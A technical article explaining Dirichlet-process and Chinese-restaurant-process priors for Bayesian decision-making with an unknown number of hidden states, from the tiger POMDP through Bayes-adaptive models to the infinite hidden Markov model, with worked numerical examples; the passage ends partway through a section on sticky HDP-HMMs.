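# Dirichlet-process and Chinese-restaurant-process priors for decision-making with an unknown number of states

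## Acting well when the number of hidden states is unknown

Dirichlet-process priors are used in Bayesian statistics to model data that fall into an unknown number of groups. A prior is a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes before seeing the data. A Dirichlet-process prior spreads its probability over models with any number of groups, so the number can be inferred from the data instead of fixed in advance. The Chinese restaurant process expresses the same idea as a rule for sorting items one at a time, in which each new item joins an existing group or, with some probability, starts a new one. Statisticians developed the theory from the 1970s on, and since the late 2000s artificial intelligence researchers have applied it to decision-making. In this work, the groups are often the possible conditions of a partly hidden world, and an agent, such as a robot or a program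 that recommends treatments, must act while it is still learning what those conditions are.

### Two doors and a tiger

In the simplest formal setting, a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent always sees which state it is in. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the agent wants the policy with the highest expected total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away is worth about 60% as much as an immediate one. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) also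 interpret γ as the probability that the run continues after each step, so that the agent maximises expected undiscounted reward in a run that ends with probability 1 − γ at every step.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent does not see the state. It receives an observation o with probability O(s′, a, o), which depends on the action a and the resulting state s′. The standard teaching example appeared in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994). An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the door with the reward gives +10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. Listening identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind one of the two doors at random and the problem starts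 again.

Reacting to the latest sound alone is a bad policy here. An agent that hears the tiger on the left and at once opens the right-hand door wins 10 with probability 0.85 and loses 100 with probability 0.15, an average of −6.5. To do better it has to add up evidence, and it does so in a belief, a probability b(s) for each hidden state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

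b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief, the factor O weights each state by the probability of the observation in that state, and the denominator makes the result add up to 1. Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum equals the old belief. If the agent starts at 0.5 for each door and hears the tiger on the left, the new probability of "left" is 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. If it hears the tiger on the left again, the probability becomes 0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15), about 0.97. If the second sound had come from the right instead, the belief would have returned to 0.5.

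| Times heard on the left, minus times heard on the right | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.99 | +9.4 |

An agent with a single move left should open a door only if it is more than 0.90 confident that the tiger is behind the other one, because at 0.90 opening has an expected reward of −1, the same as listening. For an agent with a long future, Kaelbling and colleagues computed that the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door. A round takes about 2.7 listens on average and earns roughly +4. When they lowered the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the required margin rose from two to five.

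The best first move also depends on how many moves are left. With two or three left, it is always to listen, even for an agent that is nearly certain where the tiger is, because opening a door moves the tiger and makes everything the agent has learned about its location useless. With four or more left, opening a door at once is best for some beliefs. A planner that looks two steps ahead can therefore choose a different move from one that looks ten steps ahead, and the computation needed to look far ahead limits all the models in this field.

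The belief holds everything in the past that bears on the future. An agent with a correct belief gains nothing from also keeping a diary of its actions and observations. A POMDP is therefore an MDP in disguise, one whose states are beliefs. The value V of a belief, meaning the expected discounted reward from there on under the best policy, satisfies

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

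where b′ is the updated belief after a and o. The second term is the reason why listening is worth paying for. It earns nothing by itself, but it leads to beliefs from which the agent can open a door at a profit.

### Learning the rules when the list of states is known

So far the agent has known that its hearing is right 85% of the time. Usually it has to learn such probabilities. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior distribution over them and updates it with experience to get a posterior. For probabilities over a fixed list of outcomes, the convenient prior is the Dirichlet distribution. Its parameters φ₁, …, φₖ behave like counts of past events, one for each outcome, and the expected probability of outcome i is its share of the total, φᵢ / Σφ. When outcome i occurs, the agent adds 1 to φᵢ, and the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution.

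Cleynen, de Saporta and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes*, consider an untreated cancer patient in remission who may stay in remission, relapse slowly or relapse aggressively. The doctor's counts for these outcomes are (5, 1, 0). When the patient relapses slowly, the counts become (5, 2, 0), and the estimated chance of a slow relapse rises from 1/6 to 2/7. Because the third count is still zero, a doctor who plans with these counts treats an aggressive relapse as impossible. A small positive starting count avoids this, but only if the outcome was listed in advance.

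Larger counts express more confidence in an estimate. Counts of (5, 3) and (50, 30) give the same estimate, but one new event moves the first nine times as far. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) tested the effect of misplaced confidence in a task where a robot on a small grid must collect good rocks and avoid bad ones, using a sensor of unknown accuracy. A robot that began with counts of one wrong reading to sixteen correct ones overestimated its sensor's accuracy and needed about 80 rounds to reach near-optimal rewards, while robots with weaker starting counts needed fewer.

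Counting is simple when the agent sees the state, but in the tiger problem the state is hidden, so the agent cannot tell which count to raise. Ross and colleagues start their agent with counts of 5 for hearing "left" and 3 for hearing "right" when the tiger is on the left, and 3 and 5 when it is on the right. The agent therefore expects to hear correctly 62.5% of the time (5/8), although the true figure is 85%. When it hears "left", the count of correct "left" sounds should go from 5 to 6 if the tiger is on the left, and the count of false "left" sounds should go from 3 to 4 if the tiger is on the right. The agent keeps both versions, with weights 0.625 and 0.375.

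If the agent hears "left" a second time, the first version gives that sound probability 6/9 and the second gives it 4/9, so the weights become 0.714 and 0.286. An agent certain that its accuracy was 62.5% would have reached 0.735. The learner is a little more cautious because it has to allow for the possibility that the tiger is on the right and its hearing is less accurate than it assumed. Over many rounds, it learns about its accuracy from how often listens to the same tiger agree. Two listens agree 74.5% of the time if the accuracy is 0.85, but only 53% of the time if it is 0.625. An accuracy of 0.15 would also produce 74.5% agreement, so the agent can distinguish it from 0.85 only through its starting counts, which favor correct hearing.

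### Making knowledge part of the state

An agent that learns while it acts must also choose between the action that looks best under its present estimates and one that looks worse but would improve those estimates. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in their survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, count a principled way to make this choice among the main attractions of the Bayesian approach. The method is to treat the agent's knowledge as part of the state of the world.

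Duff's doctoral dissertation, *Optimal learning* (2002), developed computational methods for this formulation, now known as the Bayes-adaptive MDP, though the idea goes back to work on adaptive control in the 1960s. Each state of the new problem, a "hyperstate", is a pair (s, φ) of the physical state and the table of counts. If the agent takes action a in state s, it moves to s′ with the probability implied by its current counts, φ(s, a, s′) / Σφ(s, a, ·), and the count for that transition rises by one. This larger problem is an ordinary MDP with known rules. Its best policy explores only as much as is worthwhile, because the value function includes the better decisions that a more informative count table makes possible later. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) notes that no such policy can do better on average than an agent that knows the true model from the start.

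The exact problem is hard to solve because the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Duff and Barto had already called it intractable in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*. Cleynen and colleagues give an upper bound of |S| × H^(|S|²|A|) hyperstates for a horizon of H steps, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For two states, two actions and ten steps, the bound is 200 million.

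*Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) extends the construction to hidden states. The counts become additional hidden variables, and the agent holds a joint belief over the present state and the count table, as with the two weighted versions in the tiger example. Listening then helps the agent both locate this tiger and learn how far to trust its hearing with the next one. The number of combinations of state and counts with positive probability can reach |S|^(t+1) after t steps, so the agent must drop most of them. In the tiger problem, keeping only the two most probable combinations worked well, while a random sample of 64 did much worse. In a version of the rock task with 36 states, the agent needed about 50 rounds to earn as much as a robot that knew its sensor's true accuracy. These results are encouraging, but the problems were small, and in each the agent started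 with part of the model and the complete list of states.

Thompson sampling is an alternative that requires less computation. The agent draws one complete model at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that model were true, and then draws again. It has to solve only one ordinary planning problem at a time. It explores because its draws vary while it is uncertain, but it never chooses an action in order to learn about the model.

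### Choosing the number of states

All of these methods require the designer to fix the number of states in advance, because the count table has one row for every state and action and one column for every possible next state. Doshi-Velez, Pfau and colleagues (2012) point out in *Bayesian Nonparametric Methods for Partially-Observable Reinforcement Learning* that standard methods for learning a POMDP, Bayesian or not, share this requirement. They also doubt that a correct number always exists. A patient's "state", for example, could be a set of symptoms or a complete molecular description, and nothing in the problem determines which.

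More data cannot fix a model that has too few states. Suppose the tiger agent's model has only one hidden state. In that model, the sounds are random and carry no information about the doors. Opening a door at random loses 45 on average and listening loses 1, so the best available policy is to listen forever, losing 1 per step in a problem where a two-state model earns about +4 a round. After a million listens the agent's estimates will be very precise, but its policy will be the same, because a one-state model cannot represent where the tiger is.

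Giving a model too many states slows learning. With three actions, a two-state tiger model has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 transition counts, while a twenty-state model has 1,200. The agent has to fill the larger table from the same experience, and several of its states may end up as copies of "tiger on the left", each estimated from a fraction of the evidence. A large enough model can represent the truth, but when Doshi-Velez and colleagues gave some agents ten times the true number of states, those agents generally earned less than agents that knew the true number. Planning also becomes harder, because the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the square of the number of states.

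A designer could fit models with different numbers of states and keep the best, but would have to repeat the comparison as the agent reached new parts of the world. Positive starting counts don't solve this problem, because they only protect against listed outcomes that have not happened yet, and a state that nobody listed has no count. The agent needs a prior that reserves some probability for states it has never met. The Dirichlet process is such a prior, and the infinite POMDP of 2009 built a decision-making agent on it. Can an agent learn how many states its world has along with the rules, and can it then still plan far enough ahead to benefit from what it has learned?

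## The Dirichlet process and the Chinese restaurant process, 1973–2006

The Dirichlet process was introduced for a statistical problem with no agent or hidden states, that of estimating the distribution that produced a sample of measurements without assuming that it is normal or has any other standard shape. A Bayesian treatment needs a prior over all possible distributions. Ferguson (1973), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems*, wanted this prior to cover a large set of distributions and its posterior to be easy to compute. Ferguson called these aims antagonistic because a prior often achieves one at the expense of the other, but the Dirichlet process achieves both.

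### Dirichlet weights on every partition

The Dirichlet process has two parameters. The base distribution H is the statistician's prior guess at the unknown distribution, and the concentration parameter α, a positive number, expresses confidence in that guess. Write G for the unknown distribution. G follows a Dirichlet process, in symbols G ~ DP(α, H), if for every way of cutting the set of possible outcomes into finitely many pieces A₁, …, Aᵣ,

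(G(A₁), …, G(Aᵣ)) ~ Dirichlet(αH(A₁), …, αH(Aᵣ))

Here G(A) is the probability that the unknown distribution gives to piece A. Each piece has a starting count, αH(A), as each possible next state did in a Bayesian agent's count tables, but nobody has to choose the pieces in advance.

Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, H is uniform and α = 4. The starting counts are (1, 1, 1, 1) if the statistician divides the range into quarters and (2, 2) if the statistician divides it into halves. The two descriptions agree because adding neighbouring entries of a Dirichlet-distributed list gives another Dirichlet-distributed list, whose counts are the sums of the original counts. Ferguson used this property to show that the infinitely many conditions in the definition are consistent with one another.

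Learning again means adding to counts. After the outcomes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the counts for the quarters become (3, 1, 1, 2), and the expected probability of the first quarter rises from 1/4 to 3/7. The same addition works for every partition, so the posterior after n outcomes x₁, …, xₙ is another Dirichlet process. Its concentration parameter is α + n, and its base distribution is

(αH + δ(x₁) + … + δ(xₙ)) / (α + n)

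where δ(x) is the distribution that puts all its probability on the single point x. This new base distribution is also the best estimate of G. It is a weighted average of the prior guess and the data, in which α plays the part of a prior sample size. With α = 4, the guess has a weight of 4/7 after three outcomes and 4% after 96. As the data grow, the estimate converges to the true distribution, whatever that is.

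Ferguson was troubled that G is discrete with probability 1, even when H is smooth. G puts all its probability on a list of separate points, so independent draws from it can repeat exactly. Suppose a statistician tests whether some data come from a uniform distribution, and describes the alternative by a Dirichlet process centered on the uniform. The Bayesian test then rejects uniformity only if two observations are exactly equal, however uneven the data are otherwise. But exact repeats are useful for grouping items, because items that share a value form a group.

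### Breaking a stick

Sethuraman (1994), in *A Constructive Definition of Dirichlet Priors*, proved in general a simple description of the points and their probabilities. Ferguson had already written G as a list of weighted random points, but with the weights in decreasing order, which makes them awkward to work with. Sethuraman leaves them unsorted. Sethuraman's talk *The origins of the stick breaking representation for Dirichlet priors* (2017) dates the discovery to the fall of 1978.

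Take a stick of length 1, which stands for all the probability there is. Draw a random fraction v₁ from the Beta(1, α) distribution, whose mean is 1/(1 + α), and break off that fraction of the stick. Its length is the probability of a first point θ₁, which comes at random from H. Then break a fraction v₂ off what remains, assign it to a second random point θ₂, and go on without end. The length of piece k is

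πₖ = vₖ ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ<ₖ₎ (1 − vⱼ)

and G is the distribution that gives probability πₖ to each point θₖ. With α = 1, every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average pieces are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the first ten cover 99.9% of the stick on average. With α = 5 the first piece averages 1/6, and ten pieces cover only 84%. A program stops after a finite number of breaks and gives the rest of the stick to the last point.

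Sethuraman's proof that this recipe produces a Dirichlet process starts from the fact that the stick looks the same after each break. What remains after the first break is a smaller copy of the whole, so

G = v₁ δ(θ₁) + (1 − v₁) G′

where G′ is independent of v₁ and θ₁ and has the same distribution as G. Choose any partition, and suppose that the probabilities G′ gives to the pieces follow Ferguson's Dirichlet distribution. A standard fact about Dirichlet distributions is that mixing in one point with a Beta(1, α) weight raises the count of the piece containing that point by 1. The point θ₁ lands in piece A with probability H(A), which is exactly the probability that the prior gives to an observation there. The right-hand side of the equation is therefore the posterior after one observation, averaged over all the observations that the prior predicts, and that average is always the prior itself.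 So Ferguson's Dirichlet distribution solves the equation. Sethuraman completed the proof by showing that the equation has only one solution.

### Seating customers

For clustering, it is often enough to know which items share a value, without knowing G itself, and Ferguson's posterior gives a rule for this. The best estimate of G after n − 1 draws is also the distribution of draw n. Draw n is therefore a new value from H with probability α/(n − 1 + α), and otherwise repeats an earlier draw chosen uniformly at random. *Ferguson Distributions Via Polya Urn Schemes* (Blackwell and MacQueen, 1973), published in the same journal issue as Ferguson's paper, described this rule as drawing colored balls from an urn and returning each one with another of the same color. Blackwell and MacQueen also proved the converse, that under the urn rule alone the proportions of the colors converge to a random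 discrete distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process.

The Chinese restaurant process (CRP) is the same rule without the colors. Lester Dubins and Jim Pitman coined the name in the early 1980s, according to Teh, in *Dirichlet Process*, an encyclopedia entry. Customers enter a restaurant that has infinitely many tables, each with infinitely many seats. The first customer sits at the first table. When customer n arrives, the probabilities are

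- nₖ / (n − 1 + α) for a table where nₖ customers already sit,
- α / (n − 1 + α) for a new table.

If three customers sit at one table and one sits at another, and α = 1, the fifth customer joins the table of three with probability 3/5, joins the lone customer with probability 1/5, and takes a new table with probability 1/5.

Stick-breaking and the Chinese restaurant process describe the same prior, and a short calculation shows this for two customers. In the restaurant, the second customer joins the first with probability 1/(1 + α). In the stick-breaking model, two draws pick the same point with probability Σₖ πₖ². The average of v₁² is 2/((1 + α)(2 + α)), and each further break multiplies the average of the squared piece by α/(α + 2). The series therefore sums to 1/(1 + α), which matches the restaurant. *An elementary derivation of the Chinese restaurant process from Sethuraman's stick-breaking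 process* (Miller, 2018) proves the general case directly, without measure theory.

A finite list of states can behave in nearly the same way, but only if its starting counts are tiny. If a designer lists 1,000 possible states and gives each a count of 1, then after 100 observations the probability that the next one comes from an unused state is still above 80%, because the starting counts add up to 1,000. If each state starts with α/1,000 instead, the total is α, and with α = 1 that probability falls below 1%. Teh explains that with starting counts of α/K, the number of states in use hardly depends on K, the length of the list, once K is large. The Dirichlet process is the limit of this model as K goes to infinity.

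### Why the order of arrival does not matter

The seating rule seems to favor early customers, but every order of arrival gives a seating plan the same probability. Take three customers and α = 1. The plan in which customers 1 and 2 share a table and 3 sits alone has probability 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The plan in which 1 and 3 share a table and 2 sits alone also has probability 1 × 1/2 × 1/3. In general, the probability of one particular grouping of n customers into K tables of sizes n₁, …, n_K is

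α^K × (n₁ − 1)! × … × (n_K − 1)! / [α(α + 1)…(α + n − 1)]

and this depends only on the number of tables and their sizes. Probability theorists call a sequence with this property exchangeable. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti states that any endless exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from some random distribution. Blackwell and MacQueen's theorem identifies the random distribution behind the restaurant as a Dirichlet process.

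Exchangeability makes computation with this prior easy. To reconsider the seat of customer 17 of 100, a program can treat that customer as the last to arrive. The seating rule then gives the probabilities directly from the sizes of the other 99 customers' tables. Without exchangeability, the program would also have to calculate how moving customer 17 affects the probabilities for customers 18 to 100.

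### How many clusters to expect

Customer i starts a new table with probability α/(α + i − 1), however many tables are already in use. The expected number of tables after n customers is therefore the sum

α/α + α/(α + 1) + … + α/(α + n − 1)

which is close to α log(1 + n/α) for large n. With α = 1 it is about 5.2 for 100 customers, with a standard deviation of 1.9, and 7.5 for 1,000. With α = 5 it is about 15.7 for 100. The number of clusters never stops growing, but each additional cluster takes longer to arrive than the last.

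The number of tables grows this slowly because most newcomers join large tables, an effect called "rich get richer". Each later customer ends up at the first customer's table with probability 1/(1 + α). With 100 customers, that table holds 50.5 on average when α = 1 and 17.5 when α = 5. The prior thus favors a few large clusters and a tail of small ones, so it would misstate the beliefs of someone who has reason to expect twenty clusters of equal size.

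The Pitman–Yor process, which Jim Pitman and Marc Yor described in 1997, weakens the effect with a second parameter, a discount d between 0 and 1. When K tables are in use, customer n joins occupied table k with probability (nₖ − d)/(n − 1 + α) and starts a new one with probability (α + dK)/(n − 1 + α). The discount thus moves some probability from each occupied table to a new one. In the example with tables of three and one and α = 1, a discount of 0.5 changes the probabilities of joining the larger table, joining the smaller table and starting a new one from 60%, 20% and 20% to 50%, 10% and 40%. With d = 0 the rule is the ordinary CRP. In the stick construction, the fraction vₖ comes from Beta(1 − d, α + kd) instead of Beta(1, α), so later breaks take smaller shares and the tail is longer.

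| Customers | Expected tables, Dirichlet process, α = 1 | Expected tables, Dirichlet process, α = 5 | Expected tables, Pitman–Yor, α = 1, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 15.7 | 20.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 27.0 | 69.4 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 38.5 | 223.7 |

Under the Pitman–Yor process, the number of tables grows like nᵈ instead of log n. In the last column, a hundredfold increase in customers multiplies the number of tables by about ten. Such power laws are common in language, where new rare words keep turning up however much text one reads, and Teh cites language models among the successful uses of the process. The Pitman–Yor rule is also exchangeable, so the same sampling methods carry over. It satisfies the general conditions for an urn rule to be exchangeable that Ishwaran and Zarepour (2003) gave in *Random Probability Measures via Pólya Sequences*.

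Because α strongly affects the number of clusters, a statistician may prefer not to fix it. Antoniak (1974), in *Mixtures of Dirichlet Processes with Applications to Bayesian Nonparametric Problems*, worked out the theory of Dirichlet processes whose own parameters are random, which allows a prior on α. The number of clusters K is the only feature of a grouping that bears on α, because the cluster sizes enter the formula for the grouping's probability only through factors without α. If 100 items form 5 clusters, the grouping is about 1,500 times more probable under α = 1 than under α = 5. If they form 16 clusters, it is about 33,000 times more probable under α = 5 than under α = 1.

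Another option is to change α on a schedule. *Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this when searching for the best molecule or reactor design, where each test is expensive and different regions of the search space behave differently. The method starts with a small α, so that a few early results do not split into many tiny clusters, and raises it as results accumulate. The designers chose this schedule for practical reasons, whereas a prior on α leaves the adjustment to Bayes' rule.

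### A prior on outcomes or a prior on groups

The Dirichlet process has two uses in decision-making that are easy to confuse. When it models hidden states, each point θₖ stands for a cluster or a state of the world, and the agent wants to learn how many points are in use. In Ferguson's original use, G is an unknown distribution of outcomes, such as the rewards from one action. The points are then possible reward values, and repeats among the draws have no meaning.

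*Leveraging priors on distribution functions for multi-arm bandits* (Vashishtha and Maillard, 2025) applied the process to outcomes in this way. A bandit is a decision problem without states, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, or "arms", whose reward distributions it does not know. The paper's algorithm, Dirichlet Process Posterior Sampling (DPPS), keeps a Dirichlet-process posterior over each arm's reward distribution. In every round it draws one complete distribution per arm by stick-breaking and plays the arm whose drawn distribution has the highest mean. This is Thompson sampling without any assumption about the shape of the reward distributions. In a simulation of maize farming with seven planting dates, the yield distributions had several peaks, including one at zero for failed harvests, and DPPS did much better than two standard methods. On six arms with rewards of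 either 0 or 1, it matched a version of Thompson sampling designed for such rewards, but took about 18 seconds for 10,000 rounds instead of two or three.

Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, extended the approach to deep reinforcement learning. The unknown distribution is over whole experiences, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Before each episode, the algorithm trains a single neural network on a randomly weighted mixture of real experiences and artificial ones from the base distribution. Vashishtha tested it on DeepSea, a grid on which an agent gets a reward only after a long run of correct moves. With 20 moves, the method learned the task in all ten runs, in about 600 episodes, while a method with an ensemble of 20 networks needed about 5,200. When Vashishtha let α go to zero, which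 removes the artificial experiences, all ten runs failed, because the agent had never received a positive reward and reweighting its past experiences could not suggest that one existed. Under exact Bayesian updating, thousands of unrewarded experiences would soon have outweighed the prior, so Vashishtha instead counts each experience according to how badly the network had predicted it.

Both papers also contain a small error in their algorithms, which build a posterior draw by mixing in the observations one at a time. They give observation i a random weight from Beta(1, α + i), but Ferguson's posterior requires Beta(1, α + i − 1). As a result, the prior's average weight after n observations is (α + 1)/(α + 1 + n) instead of α/(α + n). The difference is negligible with a lot of data, but after ten observations with α = 1 it nearly doubles the prior's weight, from 9% to 17%. Neither algorithm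 infers hidden states, since the bandit has none and the DeepSea agent observes its position.

### Sorting noisy data into clusters

Real measurements almost never repeat exactly, so a program that groups items by identical values would put each one in its own cluster. The Dirichlet process mixture handles this by treating each measurement as noisy. Each item i has a hidden parameter θᵢ drawn from G, and the program observes a reading xᵢ whose distribution depends on θᵢ. Items with the same hidden parameter belong to the same cluster, even though their readings differ. Antoniak showed that the posterior is then a weighted mixture of Dirichlet processes, one for every possible set of hidden values, much as the tiger agent had to keep a weighted version of its count table for every possible position of the tiger.

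The mixture soon becomes too large to compute. There are 52 ways to group five readings, 115,975 ways to group ten, and about 52 trillion ways to group twenty. Gibbs sampling, which came into use for these models in the 1990s, replaces the full sum with a random walk through groupings. The program starts from any grouping and then revisits one item at a time. It takes the item out of its cluster and chooses a new place for it at random, with probabilities proportional to the product of two numbers:

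- the CRP weight, which is nₖ for an existing cluster and α for a new one,
- the probability density of the item's reading, given the other readings in that cluster, or given only the base distribution if the cluster is new.

A numerical example of one step shows how the two interact. Five readings come from an unknown number of sources. Readings from one source scatter around its level with a standard deviation of 1, and the base distribution for the levels is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Cluster A currently has three readings that average −1, and cluster B has a single reading of 3. The program has just removed the fifth reading, which is 2. Another reading from A would be near −0.96, with a standard deviation of 1.15, so a 2 from A would be surprising. A reading from B would be near 2.7, with a standard deviation of 1.38. A reading from a source not yet seen would be near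 0, with a standard deviation of 3.16.

| Choice for the fifth reading | CRP weight (α = 1) | Density of a reading of 2 | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 3 | 0.012 | 0.037 | 9.5% |
| Cluster B | 1 | 0.254 | 0.254 | 64.4% |
| New cluster | 1 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 26.1% |

Under the CRP alone, the reading would join A with a probability of 60%, but the evidence lowers that to under 10%. With α = 5, a new cluster would be the most likely choice, at 64%. The program draws one of the three options at random and repeats this for every reading, sweeping through the data many times. Clusters appear when an item starts a new one and vanish when their last member leaves. After enough sweeps, the groupings are samples from the posterior, and the share with three clusters estimates the probability that there are three. Whether such estimates settle on the true number is a separate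 question.

This simple sampler can stay in a bad grouping for a long time, because to split a large cluster in two it has to move items out one by one through intermediate groupings that may be very improbable. Later algorithms propose to split or merge whole clusters in a single move. *Gibbs Sampling Methods for Stick-Breaking Priors* (Ishwaran and James, 2001) included the random distribution G in the sampler, which gives direct samples of G as well as of the groupings. Other programs use optimization instead of random sampling to fit a simpler approximate posterior, with a cap on the number of clusters. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to sort robot tasks into types.

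The CRP weight in each of these steps depends only on the size of a cluster. Zhang and colleagues added a weight for location in their search problem, because otherwise a prediction at a new point would give the most weight to the largest cluster even if all its members were far away. Agents that act over time face a similar difficulty, because an exchangeable prior ignores the order of events. That order carries information in the tiger problem, where the state stays the same after a listen and is random after a door is opened. Hidden states therefore need a prior in which the next state depends on the present one. The hierarchical Dirichlet process, which Teh, Michael Jordan, Matthew Beal and David Blei published in 2006, gives every state its own Dirichlet process over next states and makes all the processes share one set of points. Without this sharing, if H is smooth, two processes would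 never produce the same point, so no state could be reached from two others.

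## The infinite hidden Markov model, 2002–2008

A hidden Markov model is a POMDP without actions or rewards. The hidden state at each step depends on the previous one through a matrix of transition probabilities, and each state produces observations from its own distribution. Giving each state its own independent Dirichlet process over next states leaves the number of states open, but Beal, Ghahramani and Rasmussen (2002), in *The Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, pointed out that such a process never visits the same state twice. The starting state has no recorded departures, so its restaurant is empty and the next state must be new. The same holds for each state after it. Every observation would get its own state, and the model could learn nothing from repetition.

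### Sharing one set of popular states

Beal and colleagues solved this with a second urn that all the states have in common, which they called the oracle. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of moves from state i to state j so far, nᵢ the total number of moves out of i, mⱼ the number of times the oracle has produced state j, and m the total number of times it has been in use. From state i,

- the next state is a known state j with probability nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ + α),
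- the oracle picks the next state with probability α / (nᵢ + α). It picks a known state j with probability mⱼ / (m + λ) and a new state with probability λ / (m + λ).

A state with no recorded departures goes straight to the oracle, which can send the process back to familiar territory. (Most papers write γ for λ, the same letter as the discount factor.)

Teh, Jordan and colleagues (2005), in *Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, which appeared in print the next year, reached the same model from the other direction. They draw one distribution G₀ from DP(λ, H), and then draw the distribution for each state from DP(α, G₀). G₀ is discrete, so every state has to choose its next states from the same list of points. The full model is:

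- β ~ stick-breaking with parameter λ. These are the shared weights β₁, β₂, …, one for each possible state.
- πᵢ ~ DP(α, β) for each state i. This is row i of the transition matrix.
- θₖ ~ H for each state k. These parameters fix the distribution of observations in state k.
- sₜ ~ πᵢ, where i is the previous state sₜ₋₁.
- oₜ ~ F(θₖ), where k is the present state sₜ.

"Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes" also describes the model as a franchise of Chinese restaurants with a common menu. Each state is a restaurant, each customer is one departure from that state, and the dish on the customer's table is the next state. The more tables across the franchise serve a dish, the more likely a new table is to get it. These table counts are the same as the oracle's counts, so the two constructions are equivalent.

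The concentration parameter λ controls how many states are common overall, while α controls how much the rows of the transition matrix differ. Each πᵢₖ has mean βₖ and variance βₖ(1 − βₖ)/(α + 1). If βₖ = 0.5, the probability of moving to state k has a standard deviation across rows of 0.35 when α = 1 and 0.05 when α = 100. As α grows, all the rows approach β, so the present state stops affecting the next one and the model becomes an ordinary Dirichlet process mixture. When α is small, each row puts most of its probability on a few states.

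### Three visited states

Suppose that a process has made 14 moves among three states, A, B and C, starting and ending in A, with α = 1 and λ = 2. Suppose also that the oracle picked the starting state and the first occurrence of each kind of move, and nothing else. It has then picked A four times, B twice and C twice. Adding λ = 2 to these eight picks gives shared weights of 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.2 for all the states not yet seen. The probability of moving from i to j combines the counts with these weights:

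(nᵢⱼ + αβⱼ) / (nᵢ + α)

From C to A, for example, it is (1 + 0.4)/(3 + 1) = 0.35.

| Present state | Past moves to A, B, C | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C | Next is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 0 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| B | 1, 3, 1 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| C | 1, 0, 2 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The process has never gone from C to B, but that move has a probability of 5% because the process has reached B from other states. If the process now enters a new state D, the oracle's count for D becomes 1. The next state is then A with probability 4/11, B or C with probability 2/11 each, D again with probability 1/11 and another new state with probability 2/11. Under independent Dirichlet processes, the next state would be another new one with probability 1.

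Raising either λ or α makes new states more likely. Raising λ to 8 increases the shared weight of unseen states to 0.5 and the probability of a new state after C from 5% to 12.5%. Raising α to 10 instead increases that probability from 5% to 15%, but it also moves C's whole row toward the shared weights, so the chance of staying in C falls from 55% to 31%.

When there are observations, the program multiplies these probabilities by the density of each observation, as in a Dirichlet process mixture. Beal and colleagues tested their model on 30 copies of the string ABCDEFEDCB. The string has six letters but needs ten states, because what follows a B, C, D or E depends on whether the letters are rising or falling. They started the sampler with between 1 and 128 states, and every run settled on ten, occasionally moving to nine or eleven. They tested only on synthetic data. Their sampler was a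 heuristic because changing one state alters the probabilities of all the later moves, and they ignored most of that effect to save time.

Teh and colleagues developed samplers that converge to the true posterior. They trained the model letter by letter on 20 sentences from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and used it to predict the letters of 40 others. The infinite model, which needs no search for the right number of states, predicted better than conventional hidden Markov models of every size from 1 to 60 states, under three training methods. This may be because it averages over many models instead of committing to one.

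### States that do not last

Under this prior, the average probability of staying in state i is βᵢ, the same as the average probability of moving there from any other state. But many real conditions persist, as the tiger's position does while the agent listens.

Suppose one lasting state produces two symbols in random order. The data fit a single state that produces both symbols, but they also fit two states, one for each symbol, with rapid switching between them. Once a sampler has found the two-state explanation, every switch adds to the counts for switching, which makes that explanation even more probable. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011), in *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, generated data from five states that each persisted with probability 0.98. After 30,000 sweeps, the infinite model was still switching among redundant states. The redundancy also made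 its predictions of new sequences worse than those of the paper's sticky model.

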